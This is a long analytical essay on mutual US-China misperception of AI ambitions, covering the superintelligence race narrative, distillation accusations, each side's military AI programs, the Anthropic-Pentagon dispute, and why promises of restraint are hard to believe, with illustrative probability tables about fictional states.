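Hardly any of this is evidence that China is seeking superintelligence. Vance was talking about theft and surveillance, and Kratsios about a narrowing gap. OpenAI's date matches the goal China's government set in 2017 of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but a government that wants a leading AI industry doesn't necessarily want to disarm its rivals.

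Americans also disagree about what the race is for. Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Joe Biden's officials came to fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction," and David Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack." A country can win that kind of race by selling its technology, which helps explain why the Trump administration licensed sales of advanced chips to China.

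Some hawkish arguments don't require China to be racing to superintelligence. The policy analyst Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, wants the United States to have "decisive technical superiority" because he expects an uncooperative China with nearly equal AI to lower standards on weapons, genetic engineering and safety. Evidence about Beijing's plans for AGI would barely affect his argument.

### Who benefits from the race story?

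Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, disputes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. He concludes that this claim is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China to justify the race.

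Those companies have used competition with China to argue for what they want from government. OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cites the competition as a reason to build data centers faster, buy more AI for government and loosen copyright limits on training data. In 2024, opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. In 2017, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money, saying China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project." One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch."

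An executive who exaggerates China's ambitions in order to win a contract is not making the attribution error. One official saw through Altman's pitch, but officials who believe such claims may be making the error, or may just be trusting a source who knows more about the technology.

A self-interested warning can still be true, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's case depends on what China is actually doing. The people making this case are a fairly small circle. His co-author wrote the Transformer article, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for its doubts about the race.

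### What is China building?

The AI Plus initiative, the Chinese government's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI through existing industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which transformed whole economies but were not weapons that one country could keep to itself.

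China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence." The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence," so an American who reads the plan in translation may see more ambition in it than its drafters intended. Alternatively, the drafters may have left the meaning ambiguous on purpose.

Chinese companies are less ambiguous. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all named AGI as a goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim. He also promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba had already pledged over three years. Americans who believe Beijing can direct any Chinese company will see little difference between Wu's goal and the government's.

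Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. The comparison leaves out Alibaba, so it makes Chinese spending look smaller than it is. But even Alibaba's pledge comes to only about $18 billion a year, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centers. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That might have been true of some part of government spending, but it is hard to reconcile with the corporate figures.

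Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers in its data, and China had about 15 percent. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners had reasons not to disclose their machines. A five-to-one lead is large enough that the United States was probably ahead despite the incomplete data. But both countries have built a great deal more computing capacity since then, so the estimate doesn't show how large the gap is in late 2026.

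A gap like this is weaker evidence of China's aims than it seems, because American export controls would leave China short of computing power whether or not it was racing. China's focus on applications might also change if it had more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that this focus suits a country with fewer advanced chips and less capital.

How China uses its scarce chips is better evidence. A government racing to superintelligence with too few chips would have a strong reason to pool them, but Transformer reports no concerted effort by Beijing to do so. Beijing also let in American H200 chips only case by case when it could have had more. It may have judged that its own chip industry mattered more in the long run, which would be an odd priority for a government that expected the race to end soon.

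Alda and Boria can show why the use of chips is more informative than the number. Suppose Alda's cabinet starts with a 40 percent belief that Boria is racing to superintelligence, and then learns two things:

| What the cabinet learns | Chance if Boria is racing | Chance if it isn't | Cabinet's belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boria spends little on computing, during a chip shortage | 70% | 90% | 34% |
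| Boria leaves its chips scattered among many companies | 30% | 95% | 14% |

The numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that Alda would notice a central program. If Boria were racing and could hide one well enough to leave this impression 60 percent of the time, the cabinet's belief would fall only to about 25 percent.

Experts still disagreed in 2026. The historian Ferguson (2026) described two "barely controlled" AI races, one among companies and one between the superpowers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in the fall, argues that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. It also notes the absence of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. A January commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute takes a middle position. It describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit"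 and probably able to follow closely if an American one reaches superintelligence, but doubts that being first would bring a decisive advantage.

Part of this disagreement is about what "racing" means. Nearly everyone accepts that China is competing hard to build excellent models, but it could be doing that without having decided to build superintelligence before the United States does. There is only weak evidence that it has made such a decision, though some of the evidence against it is getting old. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and AI has improved so much since then that some of them may have changed their minds.

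### DeepSeek's model as a test

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had said the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call.

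Many observers drew conclusions about policy from the fact that a Chinese company had built a strong model, R1, with limited computing power. Sacks and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, each found support in R1 for something he already favored. Sacks said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had hamstrung American companies. Trump had rescinded the order on the same day that R1 appeared, so he can't have been responding to the model. Amodei argued that democracies needed better models than China's to prevail, and that export controls therefore mattered even more.

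Amodei described DeepSeek's researchers as curious people who wanted to make useful technology, and said the danger came from the authoritarian government above them. That distinction seems fair, but it means he based his view of Beijing's aims on the government's record at home and abroad, and hardly at all on R1.

Beijing's next steps are more informative. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that after Chinese companies produced models that matched the Western frontier, the government pushed harder for businesses to adopt AI, with no sign of a Manhattan-style program. DeepSeek also gave its R1 model away. A government that meant to monopolize a decisive technology would probably have prevented that. The release is only modest evidence, though, because a company that is behind can gain users by giving its work away, and no one expected a model like R1 to decide a war.

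### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. In this technique, called *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

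Anthropic could see the accounts and the patterns in their questions, and infer who was behind them. It also presented the copying as a danger to national security, because the copied models might lack safeguards and end up in military or surveillance systems. That might happen, but it is a prediction about how others would use the models, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the accounts' traffic whether the copiers intended it.

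Distillation is weak evidence of whether a company's motive is commercial or strategic, because a company that cared only about money would also have good reason to copy a better model. It also suits catching up better than getting ahead, because a model trained to imitate another's answers usually ends up near the other's level. The accusations of distillation are therefore at least as consistent with Chinese companies trying hard to catch up as with a state trying to reach superintelligence first.

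American companies have also trained models on material whose owners objected. OpenAI asked for looser copyright rules in the same submission that warned about the Chinese Communist Party. Using thousands of fake accounts is more blatant than taking a contested view of copyright law, but few Americans would treat OpenAI's request as evidence that their government wants to dominate the world.

Copying matters to American security whatever the motive, because an American lead won't last long if Chinese companies can quickly reproduce what American ones build. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, and concludes that sacrificing safety rules for a temporary lead makes no sense. A hawk could use the same figures to argue for stopping the copying.

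### How American ambitions look from Beijing

American leaders have been far more explicit about wanting to dominate AI than Chinese leaders have. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance." AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also says America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world." In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a private data-center venture with planned spending of $500 billion. That November he created the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI, in an order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

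If a target date in a Chinese plan proves that China is determined to overtake the United States, these documents are stronger proof that the United States is determined to stay ahead. Americans usually explain them differently, saying that Stargate's investors want to make money and that the Genesis Mission is meant to produce scientific discoveries. The administration likewise describes its policy as promoting innovation and security, as in the title of the White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A Chinese planner could also say that AI Plus has commercial and scientific aims.

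Some American proposals would alarm Beijing even if it read them charitably. In a 2024 essay, Amodei, a leading American AI executive, suggested that democracies might turn superior AI into a lasting advantage. He hoped for an "eternal 1991," a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Transformer describes the plan as making authoritarian countries choose between becoming democratic, in return for a share of AI's benefits, and facing a superior AI-equipped military. Amodei was not stating American policy, but Chinese leaders already fear that the United States wants to end Communist Party rule, and he was hoping for something close to that.

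How Chinese leaders interpret American data centers is harder to establish. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, also writes about American hegemony and containment. Both object to monopoly, which someone can fear without believing in superintelligence. If Chinese policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, they probably saw American spending more as an attempt to control a valuable industry, or as an investment bubble, than as a race to a decisive weapon.

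In September 2026, after Trump had decided that the US government should call all AI "Super Intelligence," he and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit to start regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while the Chinese government's version called it an "AI Dialogue," according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A suspicious reader in Beijing could have taken the American name as proof of a race, but the foreign ministry said that it respected the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and Chinese officials kept using their own. They seem to have understood that Trump was only renaming AI, though diplomats would also have avoided a quarrel over vocabulary just after a summit.

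On September 29, days after the summit, Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and mentions possible future laws. Washington was responding to a run of safety failures at American companies, an obvious cause unrelated to China.

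It isn't publicly clear what Chinese leaders made of the Accord, because their comments that week were about the dialogue and the new name. They could have taken it as evidence that Americans were worried about their own technology, or that nothing would slow the Americans down. Trump made the second reading easier by rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2. Beijing had just called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But a country that is behind has more to gain from such talks, so Beijing's statement is not strong evidence of good intentions.

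### How a false belief could become true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name *self-fulfilling prophecy* to a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumor that it is failing and withdraw their money. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the race story could work the same way. If Americans race because they believe China is racing, China may decide it has to race as well.

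Suppose Boria has no crash program for superintelligence. Its ministers think there is a 40 percent chance that Alda has one, and a 5 percent chance that such a program would give Alda a decisive advantage. Boria would lose 1,000 units if that happened. A Borian program would remove the danger but use up 30 units. Without one, Boria's expected loss is 0.4 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 20 units, which is less than 30, so Boria doesn't start a program.

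Alda's leaders, wrongly convinced that Boria is racing, announce a Manhattan Project. Boria's ministers raise their estimate from 40 percent to 80 percent, which doubles the expected loss to 40 units, so they start a program. Boria is now racing, and the Aldan ministers who said it was will probably think they were right from the start.

Speeches alone could have the same effect. Suppose Boria's ministers still put the chance that Alda is racing at only 40 percent, but have heard so many Aldans call superintelligence decisive that they raise their estimate of the chance that it is from 5 percent to 10. The expected loss is again 40 units, so they start a program. In this way, American hawks could persuade Beijing of the dominance doctrine without changing its opinion of the United States.

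American language may already have affected arguments inside China. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line on global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark, relayed by an American, but it describes a plausible way for the prophecy to start coming true, because Chinese officials who want to move faster can quote Washington and their more cautious colleagues have no good reply.

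A race that began like this would be dangerous even if each side was only trying to protect itself. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. These assumptions are the usual reasons for racing, but they also imply that a state about to lose the race would have reason to go to war.

It would be hard to tell from outside that China had started racing, because most of the likely signs have another explanation:

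| Possible sign of a Chinese race | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The government gives most of its best chips to one or two laboratories | A shortage makes it wasteful to spread them around |
| Leading companies stop letting people download their best models | They want to charge for them |
| Official plans name superintelligence as a goal | Beijing has adopted Washington's word for all AI |
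| Spending on training the largest models jumps | Better models have made the investment more profitable |

Several of these signs together would be much more convincing than any one of them, but even together they would not show that the American belief had caused the race. That would require the change to come soon after an American program and Chinese officials to cite that program as their reason, preferably in documents not written for foreigners. AI's own progress makes the timing harder to interpret. If Beijing had launched a crash program in October 2026, it could have been reacting to Trump's talk of winning or to what the newest models could do, since it had learned of both within the same few weeks.

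## How does each side read the other's military AI?

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed two documents that a Chinese officer might find hard to reconcile. On January 9, in an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War (2026), he ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance." The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) followed two weeks later and says the American goal is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them."

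An American can see dominance in AI as a way to keep the peace in Asia. A Chinese officer has to decide whether the United States seeks that dominance for some other purpose.

### What are the two militaries building?

Hegseth's AI strategy sets up seven projects. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents to help commanders with tasks from planning a campaign to striking a target. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

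The unclassified strategy mentions adversaries but doesn't name China. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, was more explicit when she announced Replicator, an earlier drone program, in August 2023. She justified the plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years by citing China's advantage in numbers.

The main American restraint is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), by a Peking University scholar, summarizes it fairly. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the January strategy orders officials to align existing AI guidance with it, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by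 statute. The directive is not a statute, so Beijing can't be sure how long it will last.

Foreigners know the Chinese program mostly from speeches, procurement notices and parades. It centers on *intelligentized* warfare, which means building AI into every part of the armed forces, from drones to command decisions. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) describes the goal as gaining an edge over the United States. Xi Jinping wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) basically modernized by 2035 and "world-class" by midcentury.

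*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA was experimenting with drone swarms, deepfake tools, ship tracking, automated decision-making and ways to find targets on land, at sea and in space. Some of the hardware appeared at a Beijing parade in September 2025, including unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets.

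A request for proposals shows what somebody in the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether it arrived or worked. Public requests also leave out secret programs. An analyst relying on them could therefore overrate or underrate Chinese military AI.

### One kind of system, two descriptions

The U.S. military has called China a "pacing threat," and the Chinese military has called the United States a "strong enemy." Both terms mainly describe strength, and a country could use either for a rival it did not want to fight. The 2026 U.S. defense strategy drops "pacing threat" from its passages on China.

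US officials have used the word "dominate" to describe both China's aims for AI and their own. In December 2025, the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, warned that China was focused on dominating AI and other technologies with military uses. A few weeks later, Hegseth ordered the US military to dominate AI.

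The same report lists ways the PLA could use language models, such as writing code for cyberattacks, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. That month the Pentagon was expanding its own staff's access to such models. In a press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), it promised staff a "decisive information advantage."

Chinese officials describe their own military AI program as responsible, much as American officials could describe theirs. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting that military AI was an irreversible trend and that China put risk prevention first, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University.

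The clearest case is from early 2026, when the Pentagon was reportedly talking to AI companies about automated tools to search Chinese power grids and other networks for weaknesses it could exploit in a conflict. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China." Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. Both statements appear in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

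American officials regard the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon as a threat because it got into US infrastructure and could disrupt the US military in a war. The cases differ because Volt Typhoon had already broken in, while the American tools were still under discussion. But both governments treat access to their own grids as a threat, and Washington, at least, treats access to China's grid as a response.

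The stakes are higher when nuclear forces are involved. In an earlier study, CSET advised American leaders to weigh the downsides before building an AI system that could track China's truck-mounted missile launchers. An American planner might want such a system to limit the damage from a nuclear war, but a Chinese planner would see it as a threat to the weapons that deter an American first strike.

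The tendency to overlook one's own similar conduct is older than AI. Abbe retells an example from Jervis about a 1967 truce in the Vietnam War. American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as proof of continued aggression. They were also sending in more troops and supplies, but didn't consider that Hanoi could draw the same conclusion about them.

### How good does each side think the other is?

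American officials have been fairly sober in assessing Chinese military AI. At the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, Chinese companies displayed truck-mounted drone launchers, aircraft that could release drone swarms, and a model of a fighter that could control unmanned "wingmen." In its China report, the Department of War judged the advertised AI features to be either aspirational or modest tools for narrow tasks. Most of the unmanned systems that used AI for navigation and coordination still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. The department also found that Chinese language models were catching up with American ones despite a shortage of advanced chips. These findings describe 2024, so they may well understate what the PLA has now.

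Chinese specialists are often more critical of the PLA than the Pentagon is. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines their writing, covering more than 50 articles according to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*. Several experts doubted that the PLA could build trustworthy AI, protect its networks or keep communications working in a major war. They also complained about poor military data, sensors, testing and standards, according to CSET's summary. Many worried that unreliable systems would kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a war uncontrollably, possibly to the use of nuclear weapons.

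Specialists who want bigger budgets have a reason to dwell on weaknesses, and what they are allowed to publish may not match what commanders believe. Even so, the articles are good evidence that some Chinese military experts have qualms about AI weapons. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, a commentary for an American think tank, Bresnick's advice is to "right-size the threat." Bresnick also doubts whether the PLA has enough skilled staff and whether its centralized command could make good use of AI advice.

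Some Americans have been less measured. Bresnick cites a 2021 headline in which a former Pentagon software chief said the United States had already lost the AI fight to China. That was a large error about capability, since American companies still had the strongest models five years later.

Chinese analysts may overrate American military AI too, but the evidence is thinner. The United States does lead in operational experience, which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, told Axios was one of the biggest differences between the two militaries. US forces used AI in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and then in Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026). Some Chinese commentators go further and describe AI as already essential to modern targeting and decisions.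 Others are skeptical. Jiang Tianjiao, a Fudan scholar quoted in Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks language models are still too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons.

Specialists in each country use the other's progress to argue for more of their own. In its summary of the procurement study, CSET says that China's fast prototyping should further motivate American leaders to reform how they buy weapons. CSET's earlier study found that Chinese experts often cite the American lead as a reason to speed up research. Both arguments can be sound, but together they produce an arms race.

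### Capability and intent

An observer can be wrong about what a rival's weapons can do, about what the rival wants to do with them, or about both. Suppose the true chance that Boria would attack Alda is 10 percent, and the chance that its drone swarm would succeed is 30 percent. Alda's ministers might misjudge either number:

| What Alda's ministers get wrong | Chance of attack | Chance of success | Chance of a successful attack |
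|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Boria's intent | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Boria's capability | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Both | 20% | 60% | 12% |

Ministers are equally alarmed in the two middle rows, but their errors need different corrections. If they overrate the swarm, a recovered drone or a reliable report on a failed test could correct them, but a friendly speech from Boria would not help. They would learn almost nothing from the drone if they were instead overrating Boria's hostility.

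Misjudging a rival's capability can also lead a state to misjudge its intent. If Alda's ministers think Boria's existing swarm is ample for defense, they will be suspicious of another, as Chamberlain was of German rearmament. Similarly, a Chinese analyst who accepts Hegseth's statement that the United States already leads in military AI might ask why it needs dominance. The question is reasonable, but the answer depends on how large and secure the lead is.

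Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that people often overestimate how well new technologies work during an early period of hype, and sometimes trust them too little later. That point is about militaries judging their own systems. They probably judge a rival's systems even less accurately, because they see the rival's advertisements but few of its failures.

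### What did Chinese observers make of the Anthropic dispute?

In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove its limits on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump barred the company from federal contracts, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for companies from adversary countries.

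On March 11 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defense ministry, about the demand for unrestricted use. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang said people must keep control of all such weapons. Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* gives a fuller text, in which Jiang warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies and suggested that the dystopia of *The Terminator* could come true. Jiang also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military hegemony."

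Jiang had good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to use AI without a company's permission, but much weaker evidence that algorithms would decide whom to kill. Hegseth's strategy asks for contracts allowing "any lawful use," and American law and Directive 3000.09 still apply. These limits may do little to reassure a foreigner, as Google's April deal with the Pentagon shows. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the contract says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

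Washington has long warned that Beijing can compel Chinese technology companies to help its army and spies. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) found Chinese analysts raising a similar concern, asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington could compel access to it. The Atlantic Council notes that it suits Beijing to make American governance look chaotic, but accepts that the contradiction in Washington's position is real.

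There is a contradiction on the Chinese side as well. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, many Chinese observers thought China had settled years ago whether companies could set limits on military use, because nobody there pretended that they could. If so, Jiang was condemning Washington for demanding what Beijing takes for granted.

Not every Chinese reading was hostile. Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the nationalist site Guancha, discussed Anthropic's accusations that Chinese companies had copied its models. It argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared powerful AI in anyone's hands, not only China's, and pointed out that Anthropic had also drawn red lines for the Pentagon. Looking at how Anthropic treated someone other than China is a good way to test whether its behavior came from hostility to China in particular.

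Some Taiwanese analysts drew the opposite lesson from the dispute. Hsieh Pei-Shiue, of a defense research institute in Taipei, argued that ethical objections restrain only democracies, which gives China an advantage in autonomous weapons. A Chinese company would find it hard to refuse the PLA, but the experts in Bresnick's study had practical reasons for caution that apply under any government, because any commander would want to avoid drones that attack their own side.

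### When a malfunction looks like an order

A military AI system may do something that nobody ordered, and the other side may mistake it for a deliberate act. Tanks and missiles mostly don't create this problem. Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to read ambiguous acts as deliberate, so a cabinet meeting may not prevent the mistake.

Washington and Beijing have disagreed about whether a strike was deliberate even when the technology was much simpler than AI. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials blamed outdated maps and a faulty targeting process. The Chinese government did not accept the explanation, and many Chinese people still think the attack was deliberate.

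Shared software could make such mistakes harder to recognize. Suppose ten Borian drones cross into Aldan waters in the same minute. Alda's ministers put the chance that Boria would order this on any given day at 1 in 1,000. If each drone had a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of straying, all ten would almost never stray at once, so the ministers could be almost certain that someone gave an order. But if the drones run the same software, one fault could send all ten across. If the daily chance of such a fault is also 1 in 1,000, an order and a malfunction are equally likely. Ministers who are used to human pilots may still treat the coordination as proof of an order.

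Boria would call it a malfunction whether or not it was one, so Alda has good reason to doubt the explanation even if its ministers aren't biased. The less Alda trusts Boria, the less an honest explanation will help.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from a Chinese perspective, warns that a technical error, a model's false output or an unexpected interaction between systems could look like a coordinated attack, so that "a failure may be perceived as intent." AI also acts quickly, leaving less time to find out what happened. Xiao thinks talk of a race makes this worse by encouraging officials to see even precautions as offensive moves.

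Horowitz is more worried about *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust their own machines too much. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and told his superiors the system had malfunctioned. An AI system for detecting launches would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones. An officer who trusted it too much might not do what Petrov did.

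In Xiao's case, the observer misreads a failure of the rival's machine, whereas in Horowitz's, the observer's own machine fails and reports an attack that the rival never made. The second could be more dangerous for a suspicious government, because the false alarm would confirm what the government already expected.

Horowitz doesn't think disaster is inevitable. The danger of accidents may make governments more careful, and those confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to hand decisions to fast, unreliable systems. There is very little evidence so far, partly because militaries have only begun to add modern AI to nuclear systems, and both governments have agreed to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

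Experts in both countries suggest similar remedies. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters. Qi wants a channel for establishing whether an AI anomaly is real, local, faked by a third party or spreading. Each side would quickly share a few facts, such as the time, the systems affected and what it had done to contain the problem, and leave blame for later.

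### Where the threatening reading is well supported

The four questions expose weaknesses in how both countries read each other's military AI. Americans saw vehicles at a parade and requests for software, but neither shows that China has a working autonomous army. Chinese officials saw a contract dispute and inferred that the United States was seeking absolute hegemony. The Pentagon's China report says that China wants to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation, but wanting a higher rank doesn't by itself show a wish to attack anyone. Each government also condemns the other for much of what it excuses in its own conduct.

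Qi is unusual in judging Washington and Beijing the same way. Qi thinks their rivalry is more than a security dilemma, because neither wants only to preserve the status quo and each hopes AI will change it in its favor. This fits Glaser's point that a state can be both greedy and afraid.

On Taiwan, the American reading of China as a threat has much better support. The Pentagon's report says the PLA must be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan by 2027, and describes preparations for an invasion, missile strikes and possibly a blockade. In 2024 the PLA practiced hitting targets at sea and on land, striking US forces in the Pacific and closing off ports. Because Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory, Chinese officials may see themselves as preventing a loss, but the preparations would be no less threatening to Taiwan.

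Some of the report's evidence is weaker. It notes that China's annual government work report in March 2025 left out the phrase "peaceful unification," but the phrase had appeared in only one such report in five years, so its absence was normal. The Taiwan Affairs Office later said that peaceful unification remained China's basic policy. Being able to win a war by 2027 also doesn't mean that China has decided to fight one.

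Beijing has good evidence for part of its reading, that Washington is willing to use force against weaker governments. When Jiang accused the United States of using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, US forces had recently used AI in seizing Maduro and were using it in Iran. The US defense strategy promises the ability to carry out "devastating strikes" anywhere in the world. This is much weaker evidence of a plan to attack China, which has nuclear weapons and could do enormous damage in return.

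Where the United States and China deploy military AI is a better guide to their intentions than what the systems can do. Nearly any modern military would want drones that can coordinate with one another, so having them reveals little about a country's aims. In December 2024, China launched its first Type 076, a catapult-equipped amphibious assault ship that the Pentagon expects to carry drones. Because the ship is built to land troops, drones deployed on it would be better evidence of China's intentions toward Taiwan than the same drones at an air show.

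## What would make one side's restraint believable to the other?

Deployments can reveal a country's aims because they require it to give something up. Keeping a drone carrier away from Taiwan, for example, means giving up a chance to coerce the island. Since 2024, Washington and Beijing have mostly offered each other promises about AI, which require them to give up almost nothing.

Washington and Beijing have each tended to doubt the other's offers. The terms may have been poor, or officials may have rated them lower because they came from a rival, as Israeli participants did in the experiment by Maoz and colleagues. Researchers can attribute the same text to different sides and compare the reactions, but diplomats rarely do, so real cases are harder to interpret.

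### What have they offered since 2024?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterward the White House said the Americans had raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither side announced a proposal that the other could have discounted. The two governments did not hold a second round before the Biden administration ended.

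The pledge to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is a better test, because the same pledge came first from Western governments and later from Washington and Beijing together. The United States, Britain and France made it in 2022. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China held off until November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in Lima. Chinese leaders may have found it easier to accept once it was no longer an American demand. They may instead have been saving it for a summit or hoping to trade it for something. We can't tell which from the public record.

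In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Three days earlier, Trump's AI Action Plan had told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, so Washington seems to object to such proposals because they come from China. But in February the administration had also refused to sign a mild declaration on AI at a Paris summit hosted by an ally. Trump was still opposing global AI rules in November 2026, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Americans therefore seem to object mostly to the content, though China's signature on the Paris declaration may also have made it less attractive to Washington.

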